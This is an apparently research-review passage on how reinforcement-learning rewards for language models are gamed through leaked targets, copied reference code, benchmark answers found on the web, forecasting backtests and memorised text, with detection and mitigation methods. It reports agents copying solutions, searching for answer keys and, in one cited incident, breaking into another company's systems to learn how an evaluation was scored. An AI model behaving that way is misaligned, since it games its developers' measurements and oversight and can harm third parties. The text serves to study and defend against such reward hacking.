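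To test whether the choice of scorer matters, Shen and colleagues repeated the BOW-Core training with two other models as the scorer. The average on the reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.9 points with one and 0.3 with the other, so the results don't seem to depend on a quirk of the original scorer. Because of the extra scoring, one training run took about 36 GPU-hours with BOW-Core and about 48 with BOW-Reg, compared with about 24 with the exact-match reward.

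### Can a policy gain by weakening its baseline?

RLP rewards a thought for improving the policy's prediction over that of a slowly updated copy of the policy that doesn't see the thought. The policy might be able to exploit this by getting worse at predicting without a thought. The copy would slowly get worse too, and every thought would seem more helpful. Halving the copy's probability for the true token would raise every reward by ln 2, or 0.69.

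However, the copy never sees the thoughts, so its score is the same for all thoughts sampled at one position. Call this score b, and let s_i be the policy's log-probability for the true token after thought i. The reward is r_i = s_i − b, the group's average reward is s̄ − b, and

r_i − r̄ = (s_i − b) − (s̄ − b) = s_i − s̄

The baseline cancels. In the following example, four thoughts lead the policy to give *nurse* different probabilities, and the copy's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25:

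| Probability of *nurse* after the thought | Reward, copy at 0.5 | Reward, copy at 0.25 | Reward minus group average, either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.22 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.79 |

The average reward rises from −0.12 to 0.57, but the update is exactly the same.

The algorithm published by Hatamizadeh and colleagues computes the copy's score once for each position in the batch, and the policy's score once for each thought at that position. It subtracts the group's average reward, multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of thoughts, and updates only the probabilities of the thought tokens. It treats the rewards as constants. The copy's score therefore has no effect on the update, and the policy gains nothing by lowering it.

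This holds with or without a group average. In any algorithm of this type, a quantity b that is the same for every thought adds Σ b ∇P(z | x) to the average update. This sum is zero because it equals b times the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always 1. *NOVER* likewise omits a comparison with unaided prediction, on the grounds that GRPO's normalisation already achieves much the same thing.

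The baseline doesn't cancel out if the developer changes the rewards before averaging them. RLPR sets a reward to zero when the reasoning makes the answer less likely than it was without reasoning. Suppose the baseline, the average token probability without reasoning, is 0.6, and two chains give 0.3 and 0.5. Both earn zero, so training favours neither. If the baseline fell to 0.2, they would earn 0.1 and 0.3, and training would favour the better chain. The baseline therefore affects the update, and removing it lowered RLPR's scores by 2.7 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on another. Still, no chain earns extra reward for having weakened the baseline, because the whole group shares the same one.

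Using the current policy as the baseline and including it in the gradient would be much more dangerous. ∇r(z) would then contain −∇ log P(a* | x), which would directly train the policy to predict worse when it doesn't reason. RLP avoids this by treating the rewards as constants.

Another risk lies outside the training algorithm, in how developers choose between runs. Training on thoughts may accidentally weaken unaided prediction, which would raise the reported reward even if the thoughts hadn't improved. A developer who runs many experiments and keeps those with the highest average reward could therefore select for weak unaided prediction, much as Krueger's outer loop selected predictors that sacrificed their current guess. It is safer to compare runs by the probability they give to the true text after reasoning, and to track unaided prediction separately.

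## Leakage of the target through the context

A reward for predicting held-out text measures prediction only if the policy can't see the text before it answers. If it can, it can earn the full reward by copying the target, without fooling a comparator or training a scorer. The target is still external, since reading it doesn't change it. Copies and strong hints can appear in the rest of the document, in files and web pages that the policy can open, and in news written after the event it is supposed to forecast. Developers also sometimes show a model the answer on purpose when they need examples of reasoning.

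### The text around a gap

RLPT's fill-in-the-middle task invites some leakage by design. Li and colleagues hide one sentence of a text and show the policy what comes before the gap, together with the sentence after it. The document about Mary might look like this:

- Before the gap: "Mary works in a hospital."
- Hidden: "Mary is a nurse."
- After the gap: "As a nurse, she often works nights."

The policy no longer has to guess, because it can copy *nurse* from the last sentence.

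The same thing can happen in mathematics, where the developer wants the policy to practise reasoning. Suppose a solution works out 17 × 24 by first finding that 17 × 20 is 340. If the hidden sentence is "17 × 4 is 68" and the next, visible sentence is "Adding 68 to 340 gives 408", the policy can copy 68 from the visible sentence without multiplying.

Using later text isn't always a shortcut. Li and colleagues added the task partly because it resembles code completion, where a programmer fills a gap between existing lines. Whether a model learns anything from a gap depends on how much of the hidden sentence the next one repeats. Their data cleaning removed near-duplicate documents and text that overlapped with the test sets, but neither step affects repetition within a document.

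Next-sentence prediction has a milder form of this leakage, because the end of an article often restates its opening. A policy that copies the opening predicts correctly but gets little training in reasoning.

### Copies in code repositories

An agent that writes software may find the solution among the files in its working folder. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models as agents on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, where the agent has to add a complete feature to an existing project. During an early run, the agent recovered the reference code in 12.33 per cent of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward. Attempts that recovered the reference code were therefore about 3.5 times as likely to earn a reward as the average attempt.

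Difficult tasks make this worse. In a screening of 3,122 new CodeWorld tasks, a faster Qwen model failed all eight attempts at 2,566 of them. On a task like that, the only attempt to earn a reward may be one that found a copy of the target, and training then reinforces that attempt relative to the seven that failed. Maco-RL also practises tasks more often once the policy has solved them occasionally, so finding a copy could lead the policy to practise more on tasks where copying works.

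Copies of the target were in old build folders, duplicate source directories, installed versions of the same project and package caches. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, one model found the official fix in the project's edit history and applied it. Zhang and colleagues deleted the copies and the revealing history, and protected the test files against changes. These measures block only the leaks that people have noticed, and an agent with internet access might still download the published version of the project.

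Sometimes the developer can't remove the reference because it defines the task. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips. Each task gave the policy a working but unoptimised program written with PyTorch, a widely used software library, and asked for a faster version in a lower-level language. The reward was

- 0.3 + (running time of the original) / (running time of the new program) if the new program gave correct results
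- 0 otherwise

Returning the original program unchanged earns a reward of about 1.3, because the copy is correct and runs at the same speed. A correct program that the model wrote itself but that runs at half the speed earns only 0.8, and a broken one earns nothing. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the original or wrapped it in other code. Baronio and colleagues point out that when a model can't do the task, such copies are probably the only outputs that earn any reward, so GRPO reinforces them heavily.

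The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn reward without cheating. On tasks that combined several operations, it still took a partial shortcut by rewriting the simple operations and leaving the one that needed the most computation in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations, so the policy could no longer earn reward by copying the original, even though it could still read it. This rule is possible because the answer has to be in a different form from the reference, which isn't true of most text prediction.

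### Benchmark answers on the web

Search agents have many more files to look through. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, examined how five openly available agents answered questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. They flagged searches and page requests that pointed to benchmark material, then had a language model check whether the returned content closely matched the question. They also measured accuracy with the known sources blocked.

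| Agent | Attempts with leakage (%) | Accuracy on those, sources open (%) | Accuracy on those, sources blocked (%) | Loss in overall accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |

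Some of the answers came from research papers, which often print a few benchmark questions and solutions as examples. One agent found such a paper while trying to identify a food shop, and asked its page reader for the "ground truth answer". Another found the answer to its question and an account of how an earlier system had solved it. Agents also read dataset files, logs of previous evaluations and a discussion thread correcting the spelling of an official answer.

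Finding the answer doesn't prove that an agent relied on it. In one case, an agent found the benchmark's answer only after establishing from independent sources that an author was a probation officer from 1988 to 1996. With sources blocked, the agents still solved between 46 and 76 per cent of the affected questions, which also suggests that they didn't always rely on leaked answers. The leaks made little difference for Apodex-mini.

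These were evaluations, but a policy trained with the same search tools could also look up answers, and rewarding each successful lookup would make the next one more likely. Pang and colleagues' remedy is to block sites that host benchmark data, filter searches and results that name a benchmark, and restrict access to local files. An answer on a page that never mentions the benchmark would pass these filters. The study's first detection step relied on similar patterns and could also miss such an answer, so the reported leakage rates may be too low. Stricter blocking would remove more leaks, but also more of the ordinary pages needed for legitimate searches.

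An agent may also target the scoring procedure instead of the answers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR examined a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

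### Forecasts of past events

Forecasting seems like a natural source of external targets, at least when the forecast won't influence the event. But waiting for events makes training very slow, so developers usually use backtests, which ask about past events and try to restrict the policy to what people knew at the time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how easily backtests give away the outcome.

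The question itself can reveal the target. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A developer who collects questions with known answers in 2025 can include this one only because she had died. Had she lived, the question would have stayed open until 2026, so the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had a similar flaw. A policy wouldn't have to work out this logic, because reinforcement learning will teach it the pattern if questions with distant deadlines nearly always have the same answer in the training data.

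The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible outcome would be known by the time of the test, which leaves fewer questions. Questions that a model writes from news reports can also hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such collection of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers got over 80 per cent right by using shortcuts in the questions.

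Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, found more direct leaks when they built a training set from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote questions and answers from each article, and another checked them and chose the best. Over 40 per cent of the chosen questions leaked the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. The second model then replaced revealing details with general wording, and a program discarded any question that still contained the exact answer.

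Without this step, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The step can still miss clues. For example, one question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. If the background text had called the new prime minister "she", a search for the exact name would have found nothing, but the policy could have ruled out most of the candidates.

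Forecasters also need news, and search engines are bad at returning only what existed on a given date. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear beside new headlines or comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and limited the results to the months before the announcement. One result was dated January 2024 but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October.

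The ranking of search results can leak information even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 ranked pages about US politics prominently, although the date had no strong connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A policy that sees these results could infer that something important will happen on that day.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) shows how leakage can remain a risk despite careful preparation. The paper describes a model trained on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, with every test forecast dated after the last training question had been settled. But the news in the prompts came from a commercial search service, and the paper acknowledges that wrong publication dates could have let in later information.

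Saved copies of the news prevent leakage more reliably than live search does. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used 17.4 million articles that a web archive collected between June 2024 and September 2025. The articles' stated publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, so the study filtered them by the date the archive saved them. A page saved on 1 March can't report what happened on 2 March, whatever date it displays. None of the 10,000 articles that the forecasting system retrieved had been saved after the cut-off. This confirms that the date filter worked, but it can't detect bias in which articles the system chose from before the cut-off.

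Chandak and colleagues used the same kind of archive but retrieved only articles published at least a month before the question would be settled. The retrieved news still improved the forecasts considerably. The one-month margin helps when an article gives the wrong date for an event, but it also excludes recent news that an honest forecaster could have used. A Qwen3 model selected the articles, and because the Qwen3 family came out after most of the events in the training questions, its selections may still have reflected later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older retrieval models or simple word counts instead, though these would probably find less relevant articles.

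Other developers filter out articles that obviously contain later information. The filter misses some, and it can also make the task too easy. If an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the article, even though a forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version.

Telling a model to ignore later information doesn't work well either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which facts date from after the cut-off. The paper proposes splitting the reasons for a forecast into separate claims, establishing when each became known, and basing the forecast only on those known before the cut-off. In its tests, combining search with this checking was better at keeping leakage low and accuracy high than using either alone. The surest test is still to ask about events that haven't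 happened yet, if the developer can wait months or years for the results.

### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions that it or another model has written. When the model can't solve a problem, they commonly show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then keep the solutions with the right final answer, and those written after seeing the answer almost always pass this check.

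Lee, Lee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how showing a model the answer affects a model trained on its solutions. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in view, kept only the correct solutions, and trained one copy of the model on each set. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with results for some other instructions.

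| Training solutions | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 95.2 |
| Written without seeing the answer | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with a request to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

The gap between the two main sets was even wider on harder problems from the AIME competition, at 71.7 per cent against 44.4 per cent. The solutions written with the answer in view were shorter, but shortening the others to match hardly changed their results.

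When the context included the answer, 47.4 per cent of the solutions stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6 per cent when it did not. The model trained on these solutions also tended to state an answer early on new problems, where it had no answer to copy. It then often wrote at length without settling on a result. It failed to finish 7.4 per cent of the test problems within the length limit, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model trained on solutions written without the answer.

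Lee and colleagues also separated the solutions that gave the answer early from the rest. Training on the early ones alone reduced accuracy to 64.2 per cent, while training on the others gave 86.2 per cent. Deleting the line in which each early solution first stated the answer, typically just over 1 per cent of its text, raised accuracy from 64.2 to 88.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that stating the answer early causes much of the loss in accuracy. Filtering out these solutions only partly fixes the problem, because even the remaining ones did worse than solutions written without access to the answer.

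The simplest remedy is to hide the answer and accept that some problems will have no solution to train on. Showing the answer only for problems the model had failed still lowered scores by 4 points, so leaving those problems out worked better in that test. The loss also depends on the model and the task. It ranged from 1 to 30 points across eight models, and the researchers found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

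These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so no policy was being optimized for a reward. But the filter has the same weakness as a reward that checks only final answers, and a policy trained this way starts reinforcement learning already tending to answer early.

### Penalties for making the answer too predictable

A leak usually makes the target much easier to predict, and a program can measure the change. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the policy rewrites questions to make them clearer, and a frozen solver model answers them. The policy earns reward when the solver is right, so it may learn to work out the answer itself and include it in the rewritten question.

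To discourage this, a separate judge model measures the perplexity of the correct answer y* given the original question x and the rewritten question x′. The reward is

R = (1 if the solver is right, otherwise 0) − λ × (1 if PPL(y* | x) / PPL(y* | x′) > τ, otherwise 0)

where λ is the size of the penalty and τ is the largest drop in perplexity that it tolerates. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

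Suppose the question is 17 × 24, "408" is a single token, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.05, which means a perplexity of 20. After the rewrite "Add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4", the probability rises to 0.25 and the perplexity falls to 4, a ratio of 5. If the rewrite also mentions 408, the probability might be 0.95 and the ratio 19. With τ at 10, only the second rewrite incurs the penalty. (These figures are invented.)

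Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly and later declined. The full method scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than the version without the penalty on two mathematics tests with three solvers. That version still scored higher than the original questions every time, so leakage had spoiled only part of what the policy learned.

The formula doesn't penalize leaked answers on easy questions. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can never exceed the original perplexity. If the judge already gives the answer a probability of 0.5, the ratio is at most 2, so with τ at 10 the policy can write the answer into the question without penalty. A lower threshold would catch this but would also penalize helpful rewrites.

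The same penalty would also conflict with rewards like RLP's, which increase when the policy's thoughts make the true text more predictable, so a large drop in perplexity may be what the developer wants. Running the check on the data before training is safer. For RLPT, for example, a developer could measure how much the sentence after a gap lowers the perplexity of the hidden sentence, and leave out the gaps where perplexity falls most. This would remove the example about Mary, but also some gaps where the later sentence is a fair clue.

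Comparing the average reward with its ceiling is less useful for detecting many of these leaks. A perfect programmer passes every test, so an agent that copies the reference code can't earn more than one that solves the task honestly. For world events, nobody knows the ceiling, as Chandak and colleagues note. A developer who already suspects the right source can measure the leak's effect directly by blocking that source and repeating the same questions, as Pang and colleagues did.

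## Leakage of the target through memory

Cleaning the prompt and blocking web pages don't prevent leakage if the policy has already memorised the text. Language models train on a large amount of web text before reinforcement learning begins, and they memorise parts of it word for word. A policy can also memorise a passage that appears often enough during reinforcement learning.

### How recall earns reward

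Suppose the policy recognises one in five of the documents about Mary from some detail in the opening, and has memorised the next word. For the rest it can use only the usual frequencies. With an exact-match reward it can average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 without these memories. With the log score it averages 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1.03) = −0.82, compared with −1.03. Under both rewards, a memorised word scores the same as an identical prediction reached by good reasoning.

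Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a passage it always recalls, because all its attempts earn the same reward. Passages it recalls only sometimes matter more. If two of eight attempts recall the target word and the other six guess wrong, training reinforces everything in the two successful attempts. In those attempts, the policy may have reasoned only about which text the passage came from, and not about what should follow.

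Such a habit could spread beyond the passages where a model learned it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on factual data with no personal information. Afterwards, DeepSeek-V3.1's score for reproducing memorised personal information, such as email addresses, rose from 0.155 to 0.370. That training was meant to improve factual recall, so a reward for predicting documents might strengthen recall less.

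### Completing half a question

A simple test for memorised text is to show a model the beginning and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with mathematics benchmarks in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025). In one example, the models saw only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks for how many n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

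The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

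The last two benchmarks appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions but only 2.0% of the incomplete LiveMathBench ones. Mathematical skill does not easily explain this difference, since nobody can solve a question whose second half is missing.

The test produces more false alarms when the model is given more of the question. With 80 per cent visible, both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama completed 5 per cent of the LiveMathBench questions exactly, probably because the few missing words were easy to guess. The test can also miss memorised answers, because a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

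### Gains from random rewards

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a strange result from a month earlier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, some of them useless as guides to the right answer. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 and improved under all of them:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
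| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the useless rewards or got worse. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

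Part of the gain may reflect a starting score that was too low. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement disappeared when they measured the starting model without its chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

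Of the several explanations for the rest, Shao and colleagues emphasise GRPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.85 never does, because it would have to reach 1.02. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without, and training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent.

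Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculated that clipping changed the update by less than a seventeenth of its typical size. That calculation is less persuasive than the runs, because updates from random rewards mostly cancel out, so a small but consistent effect from clipping could eventually outweigh them. Shao and colleagues kept clipping as the main explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

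Wu's team blame memory. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen before, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The correct reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the true one. (They add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) This gives partial credit for near misses, which the model needed because many of the answers were long decimals. With correct rewards, the model eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave unstable training and at most small gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

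This is good evidence that random rewards can't teach long arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in more ways than whether the model has seen them. For example, writing code may help a model set up a word problem even if it can't run the code, but may not help it calculate a long decimal.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full texts rose, so the model was getting better at producing the answers even though it was modelling the questions less well. They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. They also built a detector for prompts that seemed to trigger memorised answers, and weakened the relevant neurons whenever it fired.

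The detector fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and on none of 100 LiveMathBench questions. The intervention made the model fail 19 of the 128. These results support the idea that memory contributed, but the model still answered the other 109 correctly. Yan and colleagues had treated every MATH-500 question whose answer changed from wrong to right as leaked, so their detector may have learned to recognise other kinds of improvement too.

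Other experiments suggest that memorised questions alone don't explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues found such gains in a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but not in the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They conclude that strong models benefit whether or not they have seen the test. However, they say that the models behind this Llama also showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so their result doesn't show that the gains occur without contamination.

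In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to compare two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2. One came from the end of ordinary pre-training and the other from after a further 5 billion tokens of more focused data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint's score rose from 13.5 per cent to as much as 80.0 per cent, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5 per cent.

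The best result is misleading on its own, because the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and about 0.4 points without the best run. With a different set of stored answers, the average gain was 13.7 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run got above 23 per cent without that instruction. Random rewards can therefore occasionally bring out a general skill that the model had but rarely used, even with no questions to remember.

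Gupta and Joshi consider the matter open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They also warn that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. The same is true of rewards for predicting old documents. If rewards assigned by coin toss can raise a score by 21 points, a similar rise after training on fixed text is weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the text.

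### Memorisation during reinforcement learning

How much a policy can memorise from the reward depends on whether the update trains it directly on the target. VeriFree and JEPO do this in part of the update, so each repetition of a reference answer works much like ordinary next-token training. With an exact-match reward, the policy trains on the target only if it writes the target itself.

Repeating a passage makes the policy more likely to guess the true word at least once. If the policy gives that word a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts produces it is about 8 per cent. If the passage comes up 13 times, with eight attempts each time and the same probability, the chance rises to 65 per cent. Once an attempt succeeds, training makes that guess more common, whether or not the reasoning behind it was good.

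Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, show that a model can retain something from a single training pass. They trained six models with GRPO on about 3,600 knowledge questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. For example, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still name the right mountain. They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model had become more likely to pick the false statement.

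Recall of these statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. It rose about as much whether or not the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where few attempts succeed and each success therefore gets a large advantage. An increase of about five points is modest, but these were incidental details that weren't needed to earn the reward. A correct guess about a document earns reward directly, so the policy might well remember it better.

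Training can succeed despite many passes over the same tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a policy that went through its tasks about 13 times while learning to write programs with machine-checked proofs. Its average reward on separate validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430, so it had learned much more than the training tasks. It showed signs of overfitting later in the run.

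### What the accuracies of Reinforcement Pre-Training show

Dong and colleagues trained on OmniMATH, whose solutions come from the wiki and forum of Art of Problem Solving, a popular site for competition mathematics. Their policy is derived from Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model related to those that could complete MATH-500 questions. Its earlier training data may well have included many of the OmniMATH solutions.

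Dong and colleagues tested on held-out samples, which guards against memories the policy formed while they trained it, provided that the training samples don't contain the same solutions. It doesn't guard against memories from pre-training, because the pre-training data may have included the held-out solutions.

The accuracies do not rule out extensive memorisation, because they cover only tokens where the starting policy was uncertain. Qwen2.5-14B predicted 41.9 per cent of the easy tokens and 20.7 per cent of the hard ones, far fewer than a model that had memorised the solutions would, but even the "easy" group required an entropy above 0.5. Tokens in a well-memorised passage would have an entropy close to zero, so the test would have excluded them.

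The filter may have been less effective in training, where it relied on a smaller model's entropy. The policy could have memorized a word that was hard for the smaller model to predict, and the filter would then have kept that word as a suitable reasoning exercise.

If the model half-remembers the text, the trained policy's small advantage over direct prediction could come from better reasoning or from thoughts that merely help it recall the text. Dong and colleagues write that their method encourages understanding over memorisation, but we can't tell from accuracy on public solutions which of the two improved.

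Two other results make pure recall less likely. The detector built by Yan's team flagged only 3 of 100 OmniMATH questions, though they had designed it for final answers in a different Qwen model, not for the wording of solutions. Reinforcement Pre-Training raised the score on SuperGPQA, which was released in 2025, after Qwen2.5. Part of that gain could come from better recall of facts, which is a legitimate way to answer knowledge questions. A more direct test would repeat the token predictions on solutions to competitions held after the model's release. If reasoning helped as much on those, memory of the solutions would not be the main cause of the gain.

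### Detecting text the policy remembers

Completion tests work best before reinforcement learning starts. A developer can show the starting model the first part of each passage in the corpus and remove the passages it continues word for word. This would also remove standard text such as legal notices, but a policy has little to learn from it.

After reinforcement learning, it is much harder to tell which items a model trained on. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this with AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random item from the training set above one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance. Perplexity, a standard test for pre-training data, had an average AUC of 0.51 on a Qwen model and 0.53 on a DeepSeek model.

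Tao and colleagues have the model solve a problem, then solve it again in a different way. If its uncertainty rises and falls in a similar pattern both times, it is probably following a path that training reinforced. The method reached an average AUC of 0.70 on the Qwen model and 0.64 on the DeepSeek model. On school maths questions that had probably also leaked into pre-training, it worked better for those with the weakest signs of earlier exposure. Earlier exposure is likely to cause the same problem with old web text.

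*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a model's internal states shift when key information is removed from a question. On its best model, the method had an AUC of 0.80 and found 46 per cent of the training problems while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 passages were in the training data, a test with these rates would flag 46 of them and 45 of the rest, so about half of its flags would be wrong. These rates may be optimistic, because *LaRA* compared 30 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026, and some of the difference could come from the kind of problem rather than from whether the model had trained on it.

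A developer can also check whether the policy has settled on its answer before it starts to reason. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stop the reasoning at several points and measure how concentrated the model's probabilities for the final answer are. Early certainty separated shortcuts from proper reasoning with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.93. The shortcuts in their tests came from hints in the prompt and faulty checkers, not from memory. A remembered word should also produce early certainty, but so should any word that is easy to predict. The method would therefore probably raise many false alarms on ordinary text.

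### Keeping memory out of the reward

The most reliable remedy is to use text written after the model was trained. However, such text is more likely to be machine-written than text from before late 2022, and it may quote or reprint older text. It also goes out of date, since the next model will probably train on it. Randomly generated problems avoid these drawbacks, but they cover only subjects in which a program can write the questions, and they lack most of what makes human documents worth predicting.

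Another idea is to reward only the improvement over the policy's prediction without a thought. If the policy already gives the true word a probability of 0.99, a perfect thought can raise the log score by only 0.01. This removes nearly all the reward for instant recall. But if the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9 after the policy recites the preceding lines in its thought, the reward is ln 3, or 1.10. The reward would then favour the half-remembered passages that cause the most trouble.

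Under GRPO, the subtraction doesn't change the update, for the same reason RLP's baseline cancels out. The prediction without a thought is more useful for choosing the data. A developer can run the starting model on each passage without a thought and drop the positions where it gives the true word a probability near 1. This removes memorized text along with words that are easy to guess.

Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, reduces memorisation during reinforcement learning and keeps training passages out of the test set. It can't undo what the model learned in pre-training, and it easily misses rewordings. For example, a popular competition problem may have a dozen solutions online that share their main steps but few whole sentences.

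Limiting repetition is hard because one document supplies many targets. Dong and colleagues used 256 prediction tasks in each of 1,000 steps, or 256,000 in total. If they drew evenly on the roughly 4,200 problems left for training, each solution came up about 60 times, cut off at a different place each time. When the cut falls later in a solution, the prompt contains words that were targets at earlier cuts. The policy doesn't train on the prompt, but it does train on its own reasoning, which may quote those words.

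Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that even limiting training to one pass would not prevent all memorisation. A developer can measure how much occurs by holding some passages back until late in training. If the policy does clearly better on passages it has already trained on than on new ones of the same kind, the difference is probably due to memorisation.
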